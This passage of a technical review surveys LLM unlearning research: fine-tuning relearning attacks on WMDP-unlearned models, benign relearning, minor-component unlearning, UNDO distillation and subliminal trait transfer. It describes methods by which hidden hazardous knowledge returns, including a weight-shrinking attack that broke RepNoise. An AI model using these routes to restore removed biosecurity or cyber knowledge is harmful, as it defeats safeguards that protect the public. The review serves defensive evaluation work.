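| MMLU | Second group | First group | 52 / 65 | 30 / 54 |

Layering protected the groups the model had to forget earliest, sometimes almost completely. It didn't protect the last WMDP group against fine-tuning on the first, and recovery was slightly higher than with ordinary RMU. The layered version of NPO improved protection less, but more evenly in the two directions.

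On MMLU, the first group looked nearly forgotten after fine-tuning on questions, with a score of 30%, but fine-tuning on plain text raised the score to 54%, so the knowledge was still there. On WMDP, the layered RMU model scored 15% on the first group before any fine-tuning. That is so far below guessing that the model must still have known some of the answers, unless it was just favoring a letter that was rarely correct. Layered unlearning therefore looks like stronger suppression rather than removal, which fits Qian and colleagues' description of it as a stack of inhibitors.

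The tests covered only attackers who had whole groups of facts. Someone who knew a few facts from each group would already have some from the first group, and could probably recover more. The method also takes more computation and needs careful tuning at every stage. It becomes harder with more groups, because the model has to distinguish every pair of groups. All the fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, so trying others might have recovered more.

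### Changes that are harder to reverse

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the shared change inside a full-size language model, Llama 3.1. They recorded the model's activations on the forget set and ranked the directions in which these varied, called components, from most to least variable. A few components accounted for most of the variation. These tend to reflect what many examples have in common, such as topic or sentence structure, while the many minor components reflect details of individual examples.

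With every unlearning method they examined, most of the change was in the dominant components. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set then reversed that change, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change in minor components. Their approximate theory predicts that after $T$ steps of fine-tuning, the share of the change reversed along component $k$ is

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

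where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it will have reversed only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the weights move only a little and that the fine-tuning data has the same dominant components as the forget set.

Minor component unlearning applies this idea by subtracting the average activation and the top components before computing the unlearning loss, so changing the dominant directions no longer lowers the loss. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original direction. They also combined it with CIR, which removes common directions from each weight update and which Sondej and Yang (2025) introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures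 Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. The table gives their results on Years, where the original model scored 68.4%.

| Method | After unlearning | Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning | General knowledge (65.1 originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU + minor components | 30.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
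| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 29.0 | 49.5 | 61.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without CIR, targeting minor components lowered recovery by 9 points for RMU and 2 for MLP Breaking, and the RMU model also lost general knowledge. Adding this targeting to CIR lowered recovery by a further 4 to 9 points.

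The best evidence for the explanation itself comes from a control on WMDP's computer security questions. After fine-tuning, held-out accuracy was 31.6% when the top 32 components were subtracted, 36.9% with 32 components from the middle of the ranking, and 37.6% with 32 random directions. However, the held-out part had only about 41 questions. For biology it had about 29, so the 4-point gain over CIR, measured between models with the same amount of forgetting, was roughly one question.

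A held-out score at the level of guessing wouldn't show that this method removes knowledge. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components are hard to restore because they differ from one example to the next, so fine-tuning on some facts doesn't consistently help restore others. Deeb and Roger had already identified this as a blind spot of the held-out design, since a method may hide each fact in a different part of the network, and training on some facts may then not reveal the rest. In a synthetic world, the experimenter could check whether the knowledge remains by comparing how fast the restricted and never-taught models learn the held-out facts themselves.

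### How the design goes wrong

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Leaky split | The never-taught model also improves on the held-out facts |
| Shared answer format | The improvement shrinks when the questions take another form |
| Fine-tuning too weak | The model hasn't learned the fine-tuning facts, held-out accuracy is still rising at the end, or the positive control doesn't recover |

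Fine-tuning questions can also leak a pattern that helps a model guess the correct answers without knowing the facts. Suppose a program makes the wrong options for a date by adding and subtracting a few years at random. The correct year will then tend to lie in the middle, and a model can learn from the fine-tuning questions to pick middle values. The never-taught model would learn this too, so its score would reveal the problem. This is one possible reason for the improvement that Feng and colleagues saw in a model that knew nothing about TOFU's fictional authors. A small rise may be partly chance, however. Deeb and Roger's never-taught model reached 31.2% on birthdays, but this was the best result from many settings, which could account for much of the excess over 25%.

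If the never-taught model still scores no better than guessing and the restricted model improves only on multiple-choice questions, the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. The restricted model's weights probably hold enough information to recognize the right answer but not to produce it, so a multiple-choice score alone would overstate what a user could get out of the model.

Weak fine-tuning is the easiest fault to miss because it produces the result the developer hopes for. Accuracy on the fine-tuning facts is the first thing to check, but a perfect score isn't enough, since a model can memorize 628 answers without recovering anything else. Recovery also depends on the training text, and Deeb and Roger recovered the most when they trained on the question, letter and answer together, rather than on the letter alone. Results can also mislead depending on when recovery is measured.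 *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that recovery rose and fell during fine-tuning, and that an earlier comparison had given larger datasets more steps. When every dataset got the same number of steps and recovery was scored at each one, most of the differences between the datasets disappeared.

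## Continuing training on harmless data

A company may fine-tune a restricted model on customer emails or product manuals without trying to recover the knowledge its developer removed. Sometimes that knowledge returns anyway, even though the new data does not contain it. Hu and colleagues called this benign relearning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites work on the same effect from the 1980s and 1990s, in which small neural networks regained forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones.

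### Checking that the data is harmless

The result is meaningful only if the same training teaches nothing about the target to a model that never learned it. This is easy to check with invented facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, researchers took a model that had never seen ten of TOFU's fictional authors, fine-tuned it on each of the study's harmless datasets, and asked it for the authors' names at intervals over 47 steps. It never gave a correct name.

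When facts give clues to one another, the never-taught model may improve too. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use these lists to judge whether a fact is plausible. Models retrained without the deleted facts partly worked them out from the rest of the graph. The researchers therefore counted only the gain beyond the never-taught model's own:

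$$\text{leakage}=(A'_{\text{restricted}}-A_{\text{restricted}})-(A'_{\text{never}}-A_{\text{never}}),$$

where $A$ is the score on the removed facts before the further training and $A'$ the score after it. If the restricted model rises from 10 to 40 and the never-taught one from 12 to 22, the leakage is 20 points, not 30. On one graph, an unlearning method called GraphDPO initially ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the never-taught model did. After ordinary training on old and new facts, its leakage was about as large as the original reduction.

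### Image classifiers that recover on retained photographs

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough that a never-taught model could be trained in about three hours. They trained a network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and then had it forget 500 photographs of airplanes.

The researchers chose photographs of atypical airplanes because typical ones would have left no room to observe recovery. A never-taught model recognizes a typical airplane from having seen the other 4,500, so its accuracy on typical forgotten photographs was already close to perfect. It classified the atypical airplanes correctly less than half the time.

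The researchers applied a range of unlearning methods and then fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the retained photographs alone. Three methods did especially badly. SCRUB trains a model to imitate the original on retained examples and diverge from it on forgotten ones, Circuit Breakers pushes activations on forgotten examples away from their original values, and random relabeling trains on arbitrary labels. With these methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the never-taught model's accuracy did not change. TAR, the defense designed to withstand fine-tuning, added no resistance when applied on top of other methods.

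A common privacy test did not predict this. The test uses a model's loss to infer whether a photograph was in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the never-taught model, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Training on retained photographs brought back the forgotten ones somewhat better than training on photographs the model had never seen. A test that uses only new data may therefore underestimate what a developer's own retraining would bring back.

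### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models had barely moved from the original, and they measured this in two ways. One was the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, $\lVert\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{orig}}\rVert_2$. The other, linear mode connectivity, tracks accuracy along the line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

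A barrier separates two models if accuracy collapses partway along the path between their weights. There was a barrier between the original and the never-taught model, even though both started from the same random weights, but none between the original and the SCRUB model. The more resistant methods tended to move the weights further and to create a barrier.

Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than a barrier did. One method, designed to create a barrier, succeeded while moving the weights only a little, but it resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved them far. One of those two rewards that distance directly. The other, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then retrains on the retained photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after the further training, for weight distortion and for retraining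 on the retained photographs under weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100 → 100 | 93.8 → 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 → 66.1 | 88.2 → 92.8 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5 → 61.1 | 84.5 → 90.1 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8 → 58.6 | 86.0 → 89.6 |

Even weight distortion allowed a rise of 13 to 18 points. Some of this rise may come from repair of general damage rather than recovered memory, because accuracy on new photographs rose as well. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so resistance is hard to separate from damage. The method that rewards distance became vulnerable when the researchers reused its settings on a network with about twice as many weights.

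Neither measure can prove removal. Reordering a network's neurons and their connections may put the new weights far from the old ones, often with a barrier in between, but the network still computes exactly the same outputs and relearns just as quickly.

### Shared subject or shared sentence form

In 2024, Hu and colleagues used a toy experiment to propose what harmless text must have in common with forgotten text to bring it back in a language model. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of common first names, and repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" in some lists of male names. After unlearning those lists, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony", and tested it on 100 new lists ending in that name.

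When the pair had appeared seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three appearances the rate reached only 23%, and with one it stayed at zero. Hu and colleagues argued that unlearning lowers the probability of each name but leaves the association between them, so training on one name raises the probability of the other again. They used the number of appearances to vary the strength of the association, but this number also affects how well the model originally learned the pair.

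They also tried other fine-tuning texts, which differed in what they had in common with the forgotten lists. The table shows the fraction of tests in which the model produced the pair.

| Fine-tuning text | Ends in "Anthony" | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| English names | 100% | 20% (female names) |
| Other text | 9% (Japanese) | 9% (gibberish) |

Hu and colleagues concluded that related text works better. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, while lists of female names did about twice as well. These results were an early hint that the form of the text matters.

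*Rethinking Benign Relearning* separated form from subject. The researchers had a version of Llama-2-7B that knew TOFU's authors unlearn ten of them, and tested it on questions that give an author's birthplace and birth date and ask for the full name. One fine-tuning set contained the other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for full names in the same way, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences as

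$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same form.

| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered: same authors, other questions | Names recovered: other authors, same question form |
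|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The percentages suggest that there were only about ten test questions, so the drop from 80% to 70% may reflect a single author. Seven or eight names against none is still a large difference, and it is more striking because the questions about the same authors contain the missing names. Those questions are not harmless data under a strict definition, but neither the unlearned model nor the never-taught one learned to produce the names from them.

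Fine-tuning on other authors' names brought back the forgotten names because it restored the stock phrases that introduce them. TOFU's answers to these questions tend to begin with words like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of those words more than that of the names. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the answer. Any evaluator can run the same check before fine-tuning, with almost no extra effort.

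The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to rewrite each question in the forget set in a different form before unlearning. This lowered the forget set's similarity to the questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning brought back no names, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer worked either. The model also remembered the retained authors better, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 instead of 0.10. However, the fine-tuning still used the original question form. Questions about other authors in varied forms would be closer to the rewritten forget set and might bring back more.

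Two further experiments used real knowledge. After the model had unlearned material about Harry Potter, training it on text about Harry that answered five of the ten test questions had little effect on its scores. Training it on questions about other fictional worlds, including one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised scores to the original level or higher. But part of the gain may reflect renewed practice in answering such questions, because GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered the question, and there was no comparison model that had never been taught the material.

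In the other experiment, the model had unlearned passages from a review article about the enzyme ACE. The researchers replaced the key terms in the passages with nonsense, turning a family of enzymes into "stalactites", and fine-tuned the model on the result. It regained almost everything it had lost within about 24 steps. Training on questions and answers in the same form as the test worked less well, so similarity to the forgotten text mattered more than similarity to the test. But the nonsense version still named ACE, so it also shared some of the original's subject matter.

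Much of Hu and colleagues' explanation still holds. Unlearning can leave associations within the forgotten text intact, so training that revives one part can revive another. But later work has weakened their emphasis on subject. In the TOFU experiment, a shared subject restored nothing by itself, while a shared form restored most of the names. Hu and colleagues' own TOFU example, in which a forgotten book title returned, used questions about the same author from the same dataset, so it could not separate the effect of subject from that of form. The name lists suggest that sharing both has the strongest effect. In a synthetic world, an experimenter can fine-tune on four datasets of equal size, covering every combination of same or different subject and same or different form.

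Some newer unlearning methods appear to withstand harmless training better. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a term to RMU that uses one unrelated dataset, such as grade-school mathematics problems, to prepare the model for later fine-tuning. The resulting models kept hazardous knowledge hidden better than models treated with RMU alone, even when fine-tuned on tasks not used in the unlearning. Peleg and colleagues report that models treated with JensUn++ did not relearn the targeted knowledge in their benign setting. These results concern real knowledge, and comparing these models with ones never taught that knowledge would show how much of the resistance is due to removal.

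### Watching an erased rule return

In a language model, the return of a fact is visible only in the answers. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks whose knowledge is readable directly from the weights. Each network receives a row of true-or-false inputs and decides whether they satisfy a formula such as

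$$(a_1\wedge a_2\wedge a_3\wedge a_4)\ \vee\ (b_1\wedge b_2\wedge b_3\wedge b_4)\ \vee\ \cdots$$

Each group in brackets is a clause, and the formula is true if every input in at least one clause is true. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the inputs in one clause, while others suppress false positives. Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as one piece of knowledge.

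They erased clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent trained the network against the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data without the clause. They chose settings that reduced recognition of the erased clause to zero in a standard case but kept the other clauses intact. They then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses alone and counted the erased clause as recovered if the network recognized at least 80% of its examples within 60 passes.

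| Erasure method | Recovered when clauses share no inputs | Recovered when they share inputs | Distance of clause weights from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | 0.003–0.017 |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% | 0.97–1.01 |

On this distance scale, 0 means the weights point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and the task vector had left the clause almost unchanged in the weights, although the network no longer recognized it.

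The recovery score counts only correct recognitions, so a network that had become readier to answer "true" to everything would also pass. The distilled networks received the same fine-tuning and almost never passed, which makes this explanation less likely. But a lack of knowledge may not fully explain their resistance. They relearned the clause in about 14 to 17 passes when trained on it alone, yet never reached 80% when it was mixed with the other clauses. Training a never-taught network on the same mixture would show whether this is normal.

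Kodama and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning restores a clause by randomly disturbing the weights or by reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they split the change during fine-tuning into parts parallel and perpendicular to the erasure. The parallel part averaged at least 91% of the change's length for the task vector, and its averages ranged from 71% to 100% for gradient ascent. They concluded that fine-tuning tends to restore the original arrangement.

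The recovered clauses support that conclusion, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure does not distinguish movement back toward the original from movement further away. The inputs in a clause also play identical roles, so almost any training may shift their weights by similar amounts and produce a high percentage.

Fazel and colleagues' work on knowledge graphs suggests why training on other material would reverse an erasure. An unlearning method makes the model forget where someone was born by changing the numbers that represent that person. This also makes the model worse at other facts about the person, such as their employer. Further training on those other facts moves the numbers back, which also restores the birthplace. Fazel and colleagues designed an unlearning method that predicts this repair and chooses changes that should survive it. It reduced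 leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the best existing method for such graphs, but did not eliminate it.

### A candidate theory for language models

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives a desired kind of reply. The paper is mainly about safety training, but it suggests that the same mathematics could explain benign relearning, where the desired reply is one that withholds the removed knowledge.

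Let $S$ be the probability of such a reply. At a given point in the reply, let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model will withhold the knowledge and $\pi^-=1-\pi^+$ the probability that it will reveal it. Let $\tilde\pi^+_i$ and $\tilde\pi^-_i$ be the probabilities that token $i$ comes next in withholding and revealing replies, and let $p_i$ be its probability in the fine-tuning data. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, each step changes $S$ by an amount proportional to

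$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi^+_i)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i(\tilde\pi^+_i-\tilde\pi^-_i)\,p_i}_{\text{drive}}\Big].$$

The drive is negative when the fine-tuning text resembles revealing replies more than withholding ones. Questions about other authors could have this effect, since their answers begin the same way as the forgotten answers. In the general formula, the model's gradients determine which texts count as similar. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether subject or form matters more, but in the TOFU experiment, the gradients from questions with the same form were much closer to those from the forgotten questions.

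The rebound depends on how varied the replies are. Suppose the model withholds the knowledge 90% of the time, and its revealing replies always start with the same token. If its withholding replies all start with one token too, the rebound is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$, a strong pull back toward revealing. If their first tokens are spread evenly over ten options, the rebound is $-0.09+0.1=0.01$, almost no pull.

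Huang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests with a fixed template lost their safety training faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later fine-tuning used ordinary instructions. This fits a result from the TOFU experiment, in which models trained to reply "I don't know" recovered almost all the forgotten names within a few steps, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

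Huang and colleagues call their account of benign relearning a candidate explanation. They did not measure the two forces directly, and their experiments tested safety, misaligned behavior and sentiment rather than forgotten facts. The theory assumes that the way training on one text affects the model's predictions for another stays fairly stable. They consider this reasonable for fine-tuning on limited data but not for pretraining, so the theory covers only knowledge learned through fine-tuning. It also covers only unlearning methods that change the model's token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, and not RMU, which changes internal activations.

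## Distilling a restricted model into a new one

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Unlike fine-tuning, which starts from the restricted model's own weights and can draw on anything they still hold, distillation can start from different weights. A student trained on a restricted teacher's outputs might end up without the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights, or it might absorb that knowledge from outputs that seem unrelated to it. A student of an unrestricted teacher can learn the knowledge from the teacher's outputs, as it could from any other text that contains it.

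### Two students with the same teacher

Lee and colleagues built two small worlds to study this. In the first, the target skill was Korean. They trained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. They trained another model of the same design on the English alone, so it was never taught Korean. In the second world, the target skills were multiplication and division. A program wrote a million problems, some as equations and some as stories about marbles or cookies, with numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. These models had 300 million weights.

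There are only 400 ways to multiply two numbers from 1 to 20, so fine-tuning on multiplication soon covers much of the test. The speed of relearning therefore means little unless we compare it with how fast the never-taught model learns.

In the central experiment, the never-taught model was the teacher. There were two students, the original model and a new network with random weights. Both trained on the original's training text, Korean or multiplication included, to minimize

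$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(v\mid x)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens after the text $x$. The quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it fell close to zero for both students. Even on Korean text, the original now made almost the same predictions as a model that had never learned Korean.

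Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on the target skill for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates. The student that started as a copy of the original model relearned the skill much faster than the other two at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the teacher.

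The two students had the same teacher, the same training text and practically the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster student must have kept something useful from its earlier training. No test of outputs on this kind of text would have distinguished them. Most unlearning methods that train on outputs try to approximate a never-taught model without having one to copy. If copying one almost perfectly leaves the skill easy to recover, making their approximation closer won't be enough to remove it.

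The original had also trained for longer in total, but this probably explains little of the difference. Longer training might help a network learn anything faster, but in the language experiment, the random student had processed more text than its teacher and still relearned no faster. Training the original on a third language instead of Korean would be a cleaner check.

### Distilling an unlearned teacher

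A developer who had a never-taught model could release it without distilling it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the distillation with teachers that had been unlearned with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU. On arithmetic, just ten steps of maximum entropy cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The researchers then trained a randomly initialized network to imitate each teacher on the original model's training data, which needed no labels.

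The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the model that was never taught the skill. Distillation had copied the teachers' behavior but left out much of their hidden skill. Similarly, distilled versions of Kodama and colleagues' logic networks, described in the previous section, almost never recovered an erased clause.

RMU's student on arithmetic improved less. Its teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The researchers suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well the teacher separates the two skills. A teacher that still gets some multiplication and division problems right gives its student some examples to learn from.

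The maximum entropy students learned from a teacher that had been trained to give every token nearly the same probability on Korean text, which a model never taught Korean would not be expected to do. Part of their relearning therefore consists of undoing this behavior. A slow start on the relearning curve could reflect this as well as missing knowledge, so the later part of the curve is better evidence of removal.

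### Damaging the weights only partly

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is Lee and colleagues' cheaper version:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which gives a suppressed model.
2. The developer makes a copy of that model and damages all its weights.
3. The damaged copy trains to imitate the suppressed model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on permitted material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

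The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to take away, and $\beta$ scales the noise that replaces them. With both at 1, the copy is a new random network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random draw.

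Raising $\alpha$ made the models harder to retrain on the removed skill, but repairing them also took more training. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the training needed for repair, and $\alpha=0.2$ already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The amount of noise, set by $\beta$, mattered much less, and values between 0.05 and 0.5 usually worked as well as the full amount or better. Shrinking the weights seems to account for most of the effect.

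At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, as measured by the normalized robustness score, with 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs them for all of it. The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher on the same text, which by a common rule of thumb adds about a third to the computation. With the teacher included, 60 to 80% of the steps would take about 80 to 107% of the computation, so the saving in labels is more certain than the saving in compute.

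The researchers compared UNDO, at $\alpha=0.6$, with RepNoise, sharpness-aware minimization and UNDIAL, which are also meant to make unlearning last. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the outputs. UNDIAL also uses distillation but does not damage the weights first. The researchers attacked every model with 40 and then 500 steps of fine-tuning. Gradient difference and maximum entropy looked good before the attack but failed quickly, and the methods built for resistance also lost much of their advantage by 500 steps. UNDO gave the best combination of permitted skill and resistance at every strength of attack.

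### A weaker result on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, using the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to zero, so the damage only shrank every weight by a quarter. The resulting models resisted relearning better than models treated with maximum entropy or RMU alone. But they scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The other resistant methods had a similar tradeoff between general knowledge and resistance to relearning.

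Stronger damage was not an option, because the model did not recover from it:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the level of guessing |

The researchers attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used for pretraining, and did not have the original data. In the toy worlds, repairing a model damaged at $\alpha=0.6$ took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's data would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. The explanation fits these numbers, but nobody has tested it by giving a damaged Gemma that much training. The researchers also had no version of Gemma that had never learned the hazardous material, so the experiment shows greater resistance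 but not that the knowledge was removed.

In one attack on Gemma, the researchers shrank the restricted model's weights by 5% before fine-tuning it. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to this than to other attacks. Slightly changing the weights may be enough to break a defense that depends on their exact values, so this attack is worth copying in other tests.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, later took a more pessimistic view of low-compute unlearning than the one in the paper. Lee expects that no method will both use little compute and withstand a determined attacker, because the same weights support many skills, and removing one means rebuilding much of the structure they share. On this view, damaging the weights is necessary but not sufficient for lasting removal, and the amount of damage needed probably depends on the size of the model, the length of its training and the skill. Xiao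 and colleagues' results with CIR, where fine-tuning on some dates brought back few of the others, count somewhat against this view, though the researchers could not rule out that the dates were still in the weights.

Lee also cited research on hidden signals in training data as a reason new weights help. According to that research, as of 2025, a student picks up a teacher's hidden traits only if the two share their starting weights. UNDO's student, however, starts from a damaged copy of its teacher.

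### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to name the owl as its favorite animal, if it had the same base model as the teacher.

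Their toy experiment shows the effect without any language. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats the experiment with 100 random seeds. A small network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits using the first ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet it classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

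A short calculation explains why this is possible. Let $d=\theta_T-\theta_S$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let $J$ hold the rates at which the outputs being matched change with each weight. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, then changes the student's weights by

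$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Whatever the inputs are, the step moves the student's weights toward the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. Because the same weights also produce the ten digit outputs, the student can pick up some of the teacher's skill. If the two networks start far apart, the approximation fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

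The guarantee covers one small step, but real distillation takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether each step toward the teacher's meaningless outputs also improved digit reading. It did on 78% of steps, though the steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit reading (average cosine similarity 0.0075). When they removed the small shared component from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. A milder remedy, which kept the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training, still left accuracy at 49%.

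Skills can pass from one model to another in the same way as an animal preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. They had this teacher write word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, removed anything containing digits or words related to the task, and trained a second copy of Qwen on the rest. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a linear formula fitted to the true data. In a second task, counting letters, the student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%.

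These teachers would show their skill to anyone who asked, whereas an unlearned teacher would not. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to the unlearned case by studying teachers that concealed a quirk. It found that their students would admit to the quirk in specific detail. Filtering out explicit demonstrations of the quirk made no significant difference, which points to subliminal learning as the main route. For some quirks, the rate of admission rose sharply and then fell as distillation went on, perhaps because the student learned the quirk before it learned to conceal it. If hidden knowledge behaves similarly, testing only the finished student could miss it.

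### When the transfer fails

Changing the base model often stops the transfer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 81%, so the model could learn the task.

How much the student learns also depends on the form of the training data. On the random-network task, a student trained on the teacher's output text learned only the answer format. The 38% came from training on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. UNDO also trains on probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone.

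Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that animal preferences passed to the student only when the size of the added LoRA weights was within a middle range, and not at all when training updated every weight. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A test for hidden knowledge in a student should therefore include prompts in the format of the distillation data.

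Later results have weakened two of these conditions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer in a small Pythia model when training updated all the weights, and also between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, although Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that it did.

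They still made a large difference when students trained on lists of numbers. In the table, a run counts as successful if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
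| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
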